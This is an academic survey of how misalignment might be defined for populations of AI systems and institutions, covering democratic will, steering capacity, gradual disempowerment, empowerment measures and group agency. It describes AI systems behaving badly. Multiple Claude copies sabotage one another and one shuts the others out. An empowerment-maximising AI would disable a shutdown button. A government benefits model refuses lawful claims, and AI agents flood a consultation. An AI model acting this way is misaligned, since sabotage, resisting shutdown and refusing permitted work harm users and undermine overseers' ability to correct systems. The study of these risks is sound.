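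Two other accounts treat democratic will as more than a count of preferences. On the epistemic account, votes are evidence about which option serves the common interest. Its main support is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 23 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, and with 101 people the figure is about 98%. On the deliberative account, people form a common will by exchanging reasons, so a vote held without discussion carries less authority. On both accounts, a correctly counted vote can still fail to express democratic will.

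### Asking the public about AI

Most attempts to find out what the public wants from AI have focused on single models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles that the model is trained to follow. Participants proposed principles on the online platform Polis and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers kept those that had support across groups with different opinions. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, and the models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The participants shaped the content, but the organisers chose the question, the sample and the method, and Anthropic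 decided what to do with the result.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a similar process for questions such as how AI assistants should handle requests for medical advice. Members of the public discussed the question online, and the language model GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into draft clauses. Experts improved the draft, and the public then revised it and judged the final version.

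Later work has paid more attention to power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes "Democracy Levels", milestones ranging from minimal consultation to substantial collective control. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) warns that including more people may not give them real power, and attributes some of the harm models cause to whom they are aligned with. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined government consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and its subtitle states that policymakers "are not really listening". A critic quoted in *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* thinks more participation is the wrong remedy and would rather make government administration itself more democratic.

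A case from Taiwan comes closer to a target for a whole population, because it dealt with scam advertising across a market rather than one model's answers. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, 447 citizens who matched the country by age, education, region and occupation deliberated in groups of ten. Within months, parliament unanimously supported new laws, and by 2025 the advertisements had gone. This is an advocate's account, and a single case cannot separate the effect of the deliberation from the effect of the laws. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should make such discussion possible for many more people while leaving the choice to them. They also list risks, including models that flatter their users and people who rely on the models too much.

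### AI systems as voting rules

In May 2026 Bachmann and colleagues proposed treating an AI system as if it were itself a voting method. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, calls such a method a social choice function: it takes in voters' preferences and returns one option. They write

$$f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) = Y$$

where $X$ is a request, $P_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ says they want from the system, and $Y$ is the response. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants prominence for its own agenda. The possible responses are like candidates in an election. The company that controls the system is not one of the voters, since it decides what $f$ is.

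Bachmann and colleagues can then borrow tests that theorists apply to voting methods:

- *Participation:* nobody does worse by stating a preference than by staying silent.
- *Unanimity:* the system does not give one response when everyone prefers another that it could have given.
- *Majority:* the same holds when more than half prefer the other response.
- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference which stakeholder holds which preference.

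A system that ignored everybody would pass the anonymity test, so they do not rely on it. Since AI output varies, they suggest counting how often a system fails each test. They also suggest comparing its response with the one it gives when it receives no preferences. They have not yet run the tests on a real system.

The formula describes single systems, but it also fits a market. Let $X$ be the state of the market, let the preferences be those of the 23 people in the pricing case, and let $Y$ be the price. A price of 20 passes the unanimity test because the three sellers prefer it to 10. It fails the majority test because the other twenty people prefer 10 and the agents could have charged it. A company can redesign a chatbot to take account of more people's preferences, but nobody designed the market, and the customers have no one to send their preferences to.

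### Why should voters decide?

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) find gaps in the case that the people AI affects should decide how it behaves. Their alternative is "epistocracy", in which moral experts decide.

Some people justify democratic control on instrumental grounds, arguing that it leads to better results, either because people know their own interests or because, by the jury theorem, larger groups can judge more accurately. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes appear to vote against their interests, and that the jury theorem could apply to a panel of experts too. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, but many people favour democratic alignment because they doubt that moral questions have one, or that anyone could show what it is.

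The other kind is non-instrumental. Whatever the results, experts who build their own values into AI may be claiming an authority over its users that they do not have, or they may be coercing them. Steingrüber and Baum think the charge of coercion is the more promising of these two, because an AI system can restrict what people do without giving them any orders. But they say that anyone who relies on it must establish four things:

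- *Limits built into AI can coerce people.* An assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce someone who can easily buy it elsewhere. It might if everyone had to shop through that assistant.
- *The coercion would be unjustified.* Experts might be able to justify it with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral theory weight according to how likely it is to be true.
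- *A democratic procedure would justify it.* But the procedure has rules of its own, such as one person, one vote, which also need a justification. People might also agree only on principles too thin to regulate anything.
- *Experts could not avoid the coercion some other way.* They could, by making sure that people can choose between systems with different values.

They conclude that a mixture of expert judgement and public input may work best, with safeguards against monopoly.

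Their point about choice applies directly to populations because it makes coercion depend on which systems are available. In the pricing case, a customer can switch sellers, but all three charge 20, so the conditions that make coercion possible are present. Yet Steingrüber and Baum say that the coercer is whoever sets a system's limits, and no one set the price for this market as a whole. The coercion argument therefore does not straightforwardly justify a vote on the price. A better reason for a vote may be that the customers have no alternative, whether or not anyone has coerced them.

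### When acceptable systems damage the process

A population of AI systems can go against a democratic decision, but it can also damage the process by which people reach one. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen to public consultations. The effort of writing a comment or an appeal keeps the number of submissions low enough for officials to read them. AI removes that effort, while many agencies still have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. A million polite, well-argued submissions could then overwhelm an agency even though each one was acceptable.

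Suppose the town opens a consultation on pricing agents. The twenty customers write one letter each. Each seller asks its agent to make the case for free pricing, and each agent obeys by filing 500 different submissions, all truthful and within the rules. The town's one official has time to read 100 of the 1,520 documents, picked at random, and can expect only one or two to come from customers. The official may well conclude that hardly anyone objects to a price of 20.

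The obvious defences have drawbacks. If the town charges a fee for each submission, the sellers can afford it more easily than the customers. If it sorts submissions with AI, any bias in the sorting affects who gets heard. Officials often take a long, careful letter as a sign that someone cares a great deal. Even if the town checks identities, that sign means little once anybody can produce such a letter in seconds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see more promise in panels of citizens chosen by lot, and in platforms where people vote on short statements instead of submitting free text. Both still need a way to confirm that participants are real people.

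There is little evidence that this already happens. The real-world example of flooding comes from after the 2020 US election, when activists sent so many public records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections. It involved no AI, and while it shows how little it takes to overload a public office, it doesn't show how often AI will do so.

AI can also affect people's opinions before they submit them. The jury theorem requires independent judgement. If all 23 voters ask the same assistant, and it has a 60% chance of being right, a majority that follows its advice will be right 60% of the time, however many people vote. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (February 2026), an earlier draft by the same team, argues that AI threatens independence more than the press does, because people consult assistants all day and in private,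 where no rival can publicly correct a mistake.

The February draft claimed that such dangers would persist even if researchers solved alignment. A month later, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues claimed more narrowly that flooding persists however well each model is aligned, but that training methods cause some of the other problems and better methods might reduce them. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it supports calling the population misaligned in the flooding case, since a fault in any one system would not explain the harm.

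The standard for judging such a population is less clear. If the agents have distorted the consultation, its result is not the town's will, and nobody knows what the town would have decided without the distortion. A critic can instead judge the procedure, since a definition that requires equal standing already sets a standard for it. The flooded consultation fails that standard because each seller has 500 chances to reach the official and each customer has one.

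### Minorities, borders and independent bodies

Equal votes can treat a minority badly. In Dowding's reception example, the theologians have nothing to drink if beer wins, and no method that gives every voter equal weight can guarantee them a drink. He says this is one reason liberals often protect such matters with constitutional rights instead of leaving them to ordinary voting. Strength of feeling cannot be the whole explanation, because he thinks we would still be more likely to side with the theologians even if the business school consisted of alcoholics whose craving outweighed the theologians' annoyance.

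Suppose the town votes 20 to 3 that the sellers must supply the good at 9 and may not close. Agents that obey the majority will slowly ruin the three sellers. One could respond that equal standing includes some protection against the majority, so this vote was never a democratic decision in the relevant sense. But people disagree about how much protection it includes, and as Dowding notes, the judges who settle such disagreements also vote. Bachmann and colleagues mention another approach, proportionality, under which a group that makes up 13% of stakeholders, as the sellers do, should be able to influence at least 13% of decisions. That might help over many decisions, but it cannot settle a single price.

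The result of a vote also depends on who belongs to the community. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) notes that AI makes it easy to take part in consultations from home, and asks whether Greeks living abroad should have a say in Greece's internal affairs, and whether Greeks living in Germany should have a say in Germany's. Suppose the three sellers live across a border, in a town where 30 other people depend on their profits. The customers' town votes 20 to 0 for a price of 10, and the sellers' town votes 33 to 0 for 20. A joint vote goes 33 to 20 for the higher price. Majority rule cannot determine which vote counts, because someone has to decide who may vote before a vote is held. Governments usually regulate what people sell on their own territory, which would let the agents charge different prices in the two towns. An AI system that had to set one price for both would be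 misaligned with at least one of them.

Public bodies sometimes lawfully do what most people oppose, as when a central bank raises interest rates against public opinion. Suppose parliament has set up an independent competition authority, and the authority lets the three sellers keep the price at 20 so that their shops survive, although polls show that most people object. Agents that charge 20 are misaligned with democratic will if it means what people want at the moment, but aligned if it means what the community has decided by its own procedures, because the community decided to delegate. The second reading fits the definition better, but only while voters can still change the mandate through their representatives. If they cannot, an old decision binds them and they have no equal say in whether to keep it.

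AI may also lead a public body to depart from its mandate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that when governments buy advanced AI systems, authority can pass from elected officials to the companies that develop the models, because the principles built into a model limit what it will do. A benefits office that relied on such a model might refuse claims that the law allows, even though neither parliament nor any official chose this policy.

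## Is misalignment the loss of people's ability to steer?

Suppose parliament learns that the benefits office is refusing lawful claims and orders it to stop. By then the office has dismissed the staff who used to judge claims, and the company that owns the model declines to change it. The refusals continue even though parliament followed the proper procedure in making its decision.

A fourth definition treats this kind of failure as misalignment in its own right. A system of AIs and institutions is misaligned when people acting together can no longer change its course, however good its current results are. The alignment target is steering capacity, the degree to which people can still make such changes. An office that often made mistakes would be aligned if people could correct them, but an office that would carry on in the same way after people wanted something different would be misaligned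 even if it paid every lawful claim on time. The definition applies even when no one holds the system's goals, because an office, a market or a whole economy can become impossible to redirect without anyone intending it.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that people could lose influence in this way comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a future in which no AI system has to seize power and each one may do what its owner asks. Their argument has six steps:

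1. People take part in large systems such as economies, governments and cultures, and by and large these produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the fact that the systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
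3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Money made in a misaligned economy can buy political influence, for example, and political influence can make more money.
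6. If several systems drift together, people end up disempowered, meaning that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on implicit alignment, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers. A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from a government that taxes AI profits and defends itself with AI. They make a similar point about culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers eventually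 lost them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

The economy is their clearest example. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so people supply most of the work and most of the demand. Farmers, drivers and baristas help provide a cup of coffee because they want wages, and the customer pays for it with wages too. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and people have less say over what firms produce. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and workers who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it.

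The pricing case shows how this might work on a small scale. Suppose the market repeats every month. At a price of 20, the ten customers who still buy are the sellers' only source of income, so the agents cannot ignore them completely. Now suppose that AI systems running warehouses start buying twenty units a month at up to 40 each. The agents can make 600 a month by charging 40, compared with 300 by charging 20 and selling to both groups. At 40 no human customer buys, so a boycott would cost the sellers nothing.

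The two percentages show how much the economy depends on people today, but they don't show that this dependence will end. Labour's share stayed near 60% for over a century while machines replaced much human work, and a sceptic could expect the same again. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones. A calculator still needs someone who knows what to calculate, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. Their forecast is based on incentives and depends on AI becoming that capable.

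Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps through shares or state payments, but make a shrinking proportion of decisions, and most economic activity comes to serve AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. A critic who cares only about welfare might find little wrong with relative disempowerment, since people could be better off than they are now.

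If the state taxed AI profits and shared them out as a remedy, people would depend on the state for their income while the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the alignment of the economy would then depend on the alignment of the government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds an account of how people might permanently lose the ability to steer. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then get less practice at making decisions, until they can no longer contest the AI systems' decisions. This too is a chain of plausible steps, which a society could interrupt at any point, for instance by having some officials keep making decisions themselves.

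### When the loss of influence is itself misalignment

In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, rather than as people's influence over it. In their argument, loss of influence is both a cause of misalignment, when AI displaces workers, and a result of it, when misaligned systems leave people powerless. By their definition, an economy that kept giving people what they wanted after they had lost all say in it would be aligned. Yet they also call relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if it never lowers anyone's quality of life, which suggests that they value influence for its own sake.

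Others come closer to defining misalignment as this loss. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that matching human intentions is not enough for safety, because AI systems can reshape those intentions. They propose preserving people's long-term agency as a separate standard. However, they also want AI systems to take over more of the judgment about whether an interaction preserves agency, so people would rely on AI to know whether they could still manage without it.

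*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further for the case of one AI and one principal. "Corrigibility" means that an AI accepts correction, and in this paper the AI's only goal is the principal's power to correct it. In one example, whether the principal likes what an agent does with a fridge doesn't count for or against the agent, but leaving the door open by mistake is a fault because nobody can reverse the damage. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) comes closest to a version for whole societies. It concludes that the best anyone can achieve is a flawed system that the community it serves can always revise.

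None of this settles how much influence people must lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic means of getting it back, so temporary delegation to AI doesn't qualify. That standard is reasonable for a catastrophe but too strict for misalignment, because people may not know that a loss is permanent until it is too late to act. Temporary powers can also grow, as those of Roman dictators and modern emergency powers tended to do when the conditions that kept them in check weakened (*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, 2026). It makes more sense to treat the ability to steer as a matter of degree, which falls as change becomes slower and harder.

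### What being in control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. The paper calls whoever sets the goals the "entity", which can be a person, a company or a looser group such as a research community. The "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach its goals.

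Their account draws on cybernetics, the study of how feedback keeps things on course, and it has four requirements. Here they are for a town that wants to bring the price in the pricing case back down to 10:

| Requirement | What it involves | How the town could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | Choosing attainable goals and revising them | The customers never learn that a price of 10 is possible |
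| Control loop | Sensing what is happening, deciding and acting, over and over | The agents change prices hourly and the town checks once a year |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | The town bans delivery fees and the agents add a packaging fee |
| Goal alignment | Parts of the system working towards compatible goals | One office fines the sellers and another subsidises them |

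"Requisite variety" is the least familiar of these. A regulator with one response can handle only one kind of disturbance, so it can't keep up with an agent that can invent a new fee every day, even if each fee is easy to ban. Volume alone can also overwhelm a regulator, as in the flooded consultation. Chin and colleagues mention courts that lose control of their work because they are swamped with fake evidence, although no AI has gained control of the courts.

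So people do not always need control over the AI systems themselves. If the town could open a shop and sell the good at 10, customers would get what they wanted even if the agents kept charging 20 and sold nothing. Chin and colleagues also stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The three sellers may control the price while the customers do not, and a town that cannot set the price may still be able to ensure that everyone gets the good. Anyone who says that "humanity" is losing control should therefore specify which people are losing control and over which outcome.

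### Can influence be measured?

Researchers on artificial agents have a formal measure of influence called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is its later observation, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it measures the influence an agent could have rather than the influence it uses. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

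Suppose the town votes on whether the price should be 10 or 20. If the agents always follow the vote, the town has 1 bit of empowerment, and if they ignore it, the town has none. If they randomly do the opposite one time in ten, the town has about 0.53 bits. But if they always do the opposite, the town has 1 bit again, because the vote completely determines the price. Voters who knew this could vote for 20 whenever they wanted 10, but voters who didn't would get the wrong price every time. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the town doesn't know that the agents always do the opposite, it has 1 bit of objective empowerment but is mistaken about how to use it.

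Empowerment also counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of a person with three moves and four possible goals. In one version, a machine lets the person flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each move, but blocks all four goals. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, which makes 9 bits. In the other version, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none at all. That gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher in the version where the person can't reach any of their goals.

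One response is to measure goals directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, ask for each goal a person might have how likely they would be to attain it if they pursued it, with later success counting for less. They then combine the answers:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^2$$

$C_h(g)$ is that discounted probability for person $h$ and goal $g$, and the exponent 2, which they recommend, favours reliable success over long shots. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. The person with the switches has none on this measure. The two measures also differ in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments without such a trap and, within each, ranked 50 situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal attainment. The average rank correlation was only 0.58,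 where 1 means the same order.

Neither measure is easy to apply to a public. In a town vote that goes 20 to 3, no single person could have changed the result. With everyone else's vote fixed, each of the 23 voters has zero empowerment, and these add up to zero, although together the voters have 1 bit. Treating the town as one agent whose action is the whole list of votes assumes that the 23 can act together, which is often in doubt. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several that interact.

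Heitzig and Potham combine individual power across a population with extra weight on the least powerful. At one setting of their formula, if four people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss. In a footnote, they mention measuring the power of groups, but they do not develop the idea. They predict that an AI maximising their measure would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. The AI would thus protect people's power in general while removing one of their means of steering it.

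### A counterfactual test

It may be more practical to ask a question that needs no formula. If most people came to want a specific change, would it happen, how fast, and with how much sacrifice? The change has to be specific because nobody can steer everything. The question is about what people might come to want because we can't tell whether they could change a system just from seeing that it already does what they want. Speed and sacrifice matter because a long enough revolution would change almost any institution.

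In the pricing case, suppose the customers want the price to return to 10 and the town has a working competition authority that can read the agents' records, fine the sellers and order changes. A case takes three months and costs 60 to run, and the customers lose 150 a month while they wait. Under the test, people can bring the price back to 10 in three months, at a total cost of 510.

If no authority can step in, the customers can still refuse to buy. A boycott by the ten who still pay 20 would cost them 50 a month in total and the sellers 100. But it works only if they hold out, and the keenest customer gives up 9.5 every month by taking part, while the agents can wait. A new seller might open and charge 12, but the agents could undercut it until it closed and then return to 20, so the price might never come down.

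An authority can also have formal power but little real influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone. If the agents reached 20 by watching one another's listings and the law forbids only agreements, the authority can do nothing. The test is then whether voters could change the law. If that took a year, the customers would lose 1,800 in the meantime, but people could still steer the market.

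The verdicts depend on the authority and not on the price. Here are four versions of the market, where "no authority" also means that the customers have no other way to move the price:

| Price | Authority | Total gains per month | If most people wanted another price | Verdict on steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Working | 200 | It would change within months | Aligned |
| 20 | Working | 150 | It would change within months | Aligned |
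| 10 | None | 200 | It would stay at 10 | Misaligned |
| 20 | None | 150 | It would stay at 20 | Misaligned |

A critic who went by welfare would prefer the third market to the second, and this definition reverses the order.

The test can miss cases where AI systems influence what people want. Suppose the authority works, but customers ask AI shopping assistants about prices and the assistants tell them that 20 is normal. If the customers came to want 10, they would get it within three months, but they never come to want it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds the same gap in definitions based only on satisfying preferences. Chin and colleagues count setting goals as part of control, which suggests a repair. An investigator should also ask whether people could come to want the change, such as whether a customer could find out that a unit costs 10 and tell the others. That requires a view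 of which influences on people's wants are legitimate, so the difficulty that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found in preferences arises here too.

### Who steers, and how well?

People may steer badly, as the town did when it capped the price at 9. Steering capacity includes the ability to lift such a cap, but people cannot undo every mistake. Suppose the town votes 20 to 3 to give the agents irreversible control of prices, and regrets it a year later. If the agents accept the vote, they end the town's steering capacity, but if they refuse, they defy the town. The definition gives a clear answer only if keeping future choices open matters more than any single choice, much as John Stuart Mill thought that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery.

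More ability to steer is not always better, either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a direct democracy would satisfy its citizens' preferences better in the long run, partly because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural shifts.

It also matters who does the steering. Any of the three sellers in the pricing case could tell their agent to charge 12, and the others would have to follow or lose their customers. The three sellers can therefore steer the market easily, while the other twenty people can't steer it at all. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way of training AI systems to accept changes to their goals, warns that the same openness would let someone turn an AI from serving society to serving private interests, and recommends care over who may make which changes. The counterfactual test deals with this by asking what happens when most people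 want a change, so a capacity that only the sellers have does not count. But the test takes "most people" from the democratic definition, along with that definition's problems with minorities and borders. Steering capacity is therefore not a wholly independent target, because someone first has to say whose capacity it is.

Another objection is that most people never had much influence to lose. Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been losing control of things, and they report that some writers deny we ever had control of AI. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that shaping conditions and incentives is also a way to get what one wants, so it counts as control, though imperfect. The argument about implicit alignment is a further reply. Even people without a vote had some leverage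 because their rulers needed them, as totalitarian states needed human guards, and AI could remove that leverage too.

The objection does show that "can no longer" is ambiguous. If misalignment required a loss, a system that nobody had ever been able to change would not count as misaligned. It seems better to look at how much capacity people have now to steer the system, whatever they had before. Some institutions would then have been misaligned long before AI, which is acceptable because the definition is meant to cover institutions as well as machines.

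### A benevolent system that nobody can steer

The hardest case for the definition is the market in which the agents charge 10 and nobody can make them charge anything else. Everyone who wants the good gets it, total gains are at their maximum, and the customers are content, so calling this market misaligned seems perverse.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons to worry about a benevolent AI in charge. People may learn that their original idea of alignment was wrong, especially if the AI has changed how they live. The AI may also change, or build a successor with different goals. If the cost of the good rises to 15 and the agents, which nobody can adjust, keep charging 10, sellers lose 5 on every sale and close, and total gains fall to zero. A price of 15 would have kept fifteen customers buying, with total gains of 112.5. Better agents would have raised the price with the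 cost, but people would still be unable to correct whatever else their designers had failed to foresee.

On this argument, people's ability to steer matters because it protects their welfare if the agents go wrong. Anyone who values it only for that reason should call the market that charges 10 risky rather than misaligned, and should be willing to give it up if the agents proved reliable enough. Calling the market misaligned is justified only if people are entitled to govern what they share even when a machine would do it better.

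## Does the term require a collective agent?

A market that charges 10 and cannot be steered may be risky or unjust, but it doesn't want anything. None of the four definitions requires it to. Some people would object to all of them for that reason. When researchers call a single AI system misaligned, they often mean that it has the wrong goals, and a market without goals can't have wrong ones. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what sort of mismatch misalignment is, and there are three main views:

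- *The agent view.* Misalignment is a mismatch between the bearer's goals and the alignment target. A population can be misaligned only if it is a collective agent with goals of its own.
- *The relational view.* Misalignment is a mismatch between what the bearer does and the target. The bearer needs no goals, so a market or a public office can qualify.
- *The conflict view.* Misalignment is a clash among the goals of the population's own members. The members need goals, but the population doesn't, and there is no outside target.

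### When is a group an agent?

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for agency, building on his earlier work with Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), has states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. These conditions don't require a brain, and List thinks that companies, courts, states and AI systems can meet them.

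List defends taking statements such as "the company wants more profit" literally, rather than as shorthand for what its managers want. Economists explain firms, and many scholars of international relations explain states, by treating each as a single rational agent. If we can't explain how something behaves without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them, just as physicists' reliance on electromagnetic fields gives us a reason to believe in the fields. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour we can't explain otherwise. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike, although the strikers cooperate on purpose. Members of a group agent can still disagree deeply about its aims. But a group needs some organisation to have coherent beliefs, because majority votes can produce contradictory judgments even when every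 member is consistent (the discursive dilemma).

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a looser test. Something passes if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the "intentional stance" towards it. A person passes, but a volcano fails because physics predicts its behaviour better. Dennett thought being an agent consists in passing this test, whereas List treats passing only as evidence that the three conditions hold.

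We can take the intentional stance towards the three pricing agents together by treating them as one seller who wants the highest total profit. Among whole-number prices, that seller would choose 20, as the agents do, because 20 brings in 100 while 19 and 21 each bring in 99. But three separate agents would also choose 20 if each wanted profit for its own seller and expected the others to match any cut. The correct prediction therefore doesn't show that there is a fourth, collective agent.

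Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experimental test for agency. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay where it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that would change its price if customers became more sensitive to price is an agent.

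The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse slips to the opposite side one time in four. The mouse heads right because this gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 probability of finding the cheese, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If an experimenter makes the mouse slip three times in four, it heads left once it has learned this, because slipping will usually carry it to the right. If the experimenter then makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. This shows that it cared about the cheese and not about being on the right, so the method identifies the goal as well as the agent.

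A similar experiment could distinguish one agent from three in the pricing case. Suppose Ada's cost of supplying a unit rises to 15, while the other two sellers' cost stays at 10. A single agent that wanted the highest total profit would have Ada stop selling, since the other two could serve all ten customers and still make 100. An agent that served only Ada would keep selling at 20 and make 5 on each unit. The investigator would have to make sure that the others weren't paying Ada to stop, because then the two cases would look the same.

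However, the test merges agents that share a goal, so it treats a human and a robot working towards the same thing as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. The result also depends on what the investigator includes in the model. One common way to train AI pairs an "actor", which chooses actions, with a "critic", which estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this setup contains two agents with different goals, a coarser one contains a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate. Whether a population is an agent may likewise depend on how detailed the model is.

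A group could also come to have goals that none of its members has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this emergent agency and separates emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony can build a mound, which no single termite can do. The paper adopts Dennett's standard for ascribing goals, under which it is useful to say that the colony wants a mound, because this predicts a great deal, but not that one termite does. Among AI systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. This new capability wouldn't require a new goal. The paper's hypothetical example of an emergent goal is a group of moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, subtly but systematically. It describes the subject as still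 quite speculative because such phenomena are hard to identify.

### Conflict among the members

The best-developed version of the conflict view is the score that Kierans and colleagues propose, the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals. In its full form, goals can clash partly, and members can care about an issue to different degrees:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} c_{ab}\sqrt{w_a w_b}$$

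Here $c_{ab}$ is the conflict between the goals of members $a$ and $b$, from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive), and $w_a$ is how much $a$ cares, also from 0 to 1. The score is the average over all pairs. Kierans and colleagues apply it to a customer who wants to avoid impulse-buying household goods (weight 0.6), a shop that wants to clear its stock (0.7), and the shop's AI recommender, which tries to get customers to spend as much as possible (1.0).

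| Pair | Conflict | Combined weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Shop and recommender | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42. For groceries, where the customer wants convenience and every conflict value is 0.1, the score is 0.09. This fits the intuition that a recommender can help with the weekly shop and be a nuisance late at night.

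The score works less well in the pricing case. If the three agents all want a price of 20, their score is 0, which Kierans and colleagues interpret as perfect alignment. Adding the twenty customers, who want 10, raises it to 120/506, or about 0.24. With 1,000 customers instead of twenty, it falls to 0.006, although the agents are now overcharging or shutting out fifty times as many people. The score falls because two members picked at random are now almost always both customers. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores power relations, which are what matter here, since the three agents set the price and the thousand customers can't.

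Chin and colleagues make compatible goals a requirement for control. They note that two parts of an organisation can clash even when they share a higher goal, because that goal doesn't settle everything the parts do. They also describe "vertical alignment", in which the goals of the parts fit the goal of the whole. Vertical alignment requires the whole to have a goal, so it fits the agent view better.

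### Three agents and one piece of software

Anthropic's August 2026 research includes an experiment on a group that had no shared goal. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model and one piece of Python software. Anthropic told each copy to migrate the software to a different programming language, without telling it that the others existed, and observed them for four hours. It did 120 runs per model. With every model tested, copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other.

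Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on taking part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
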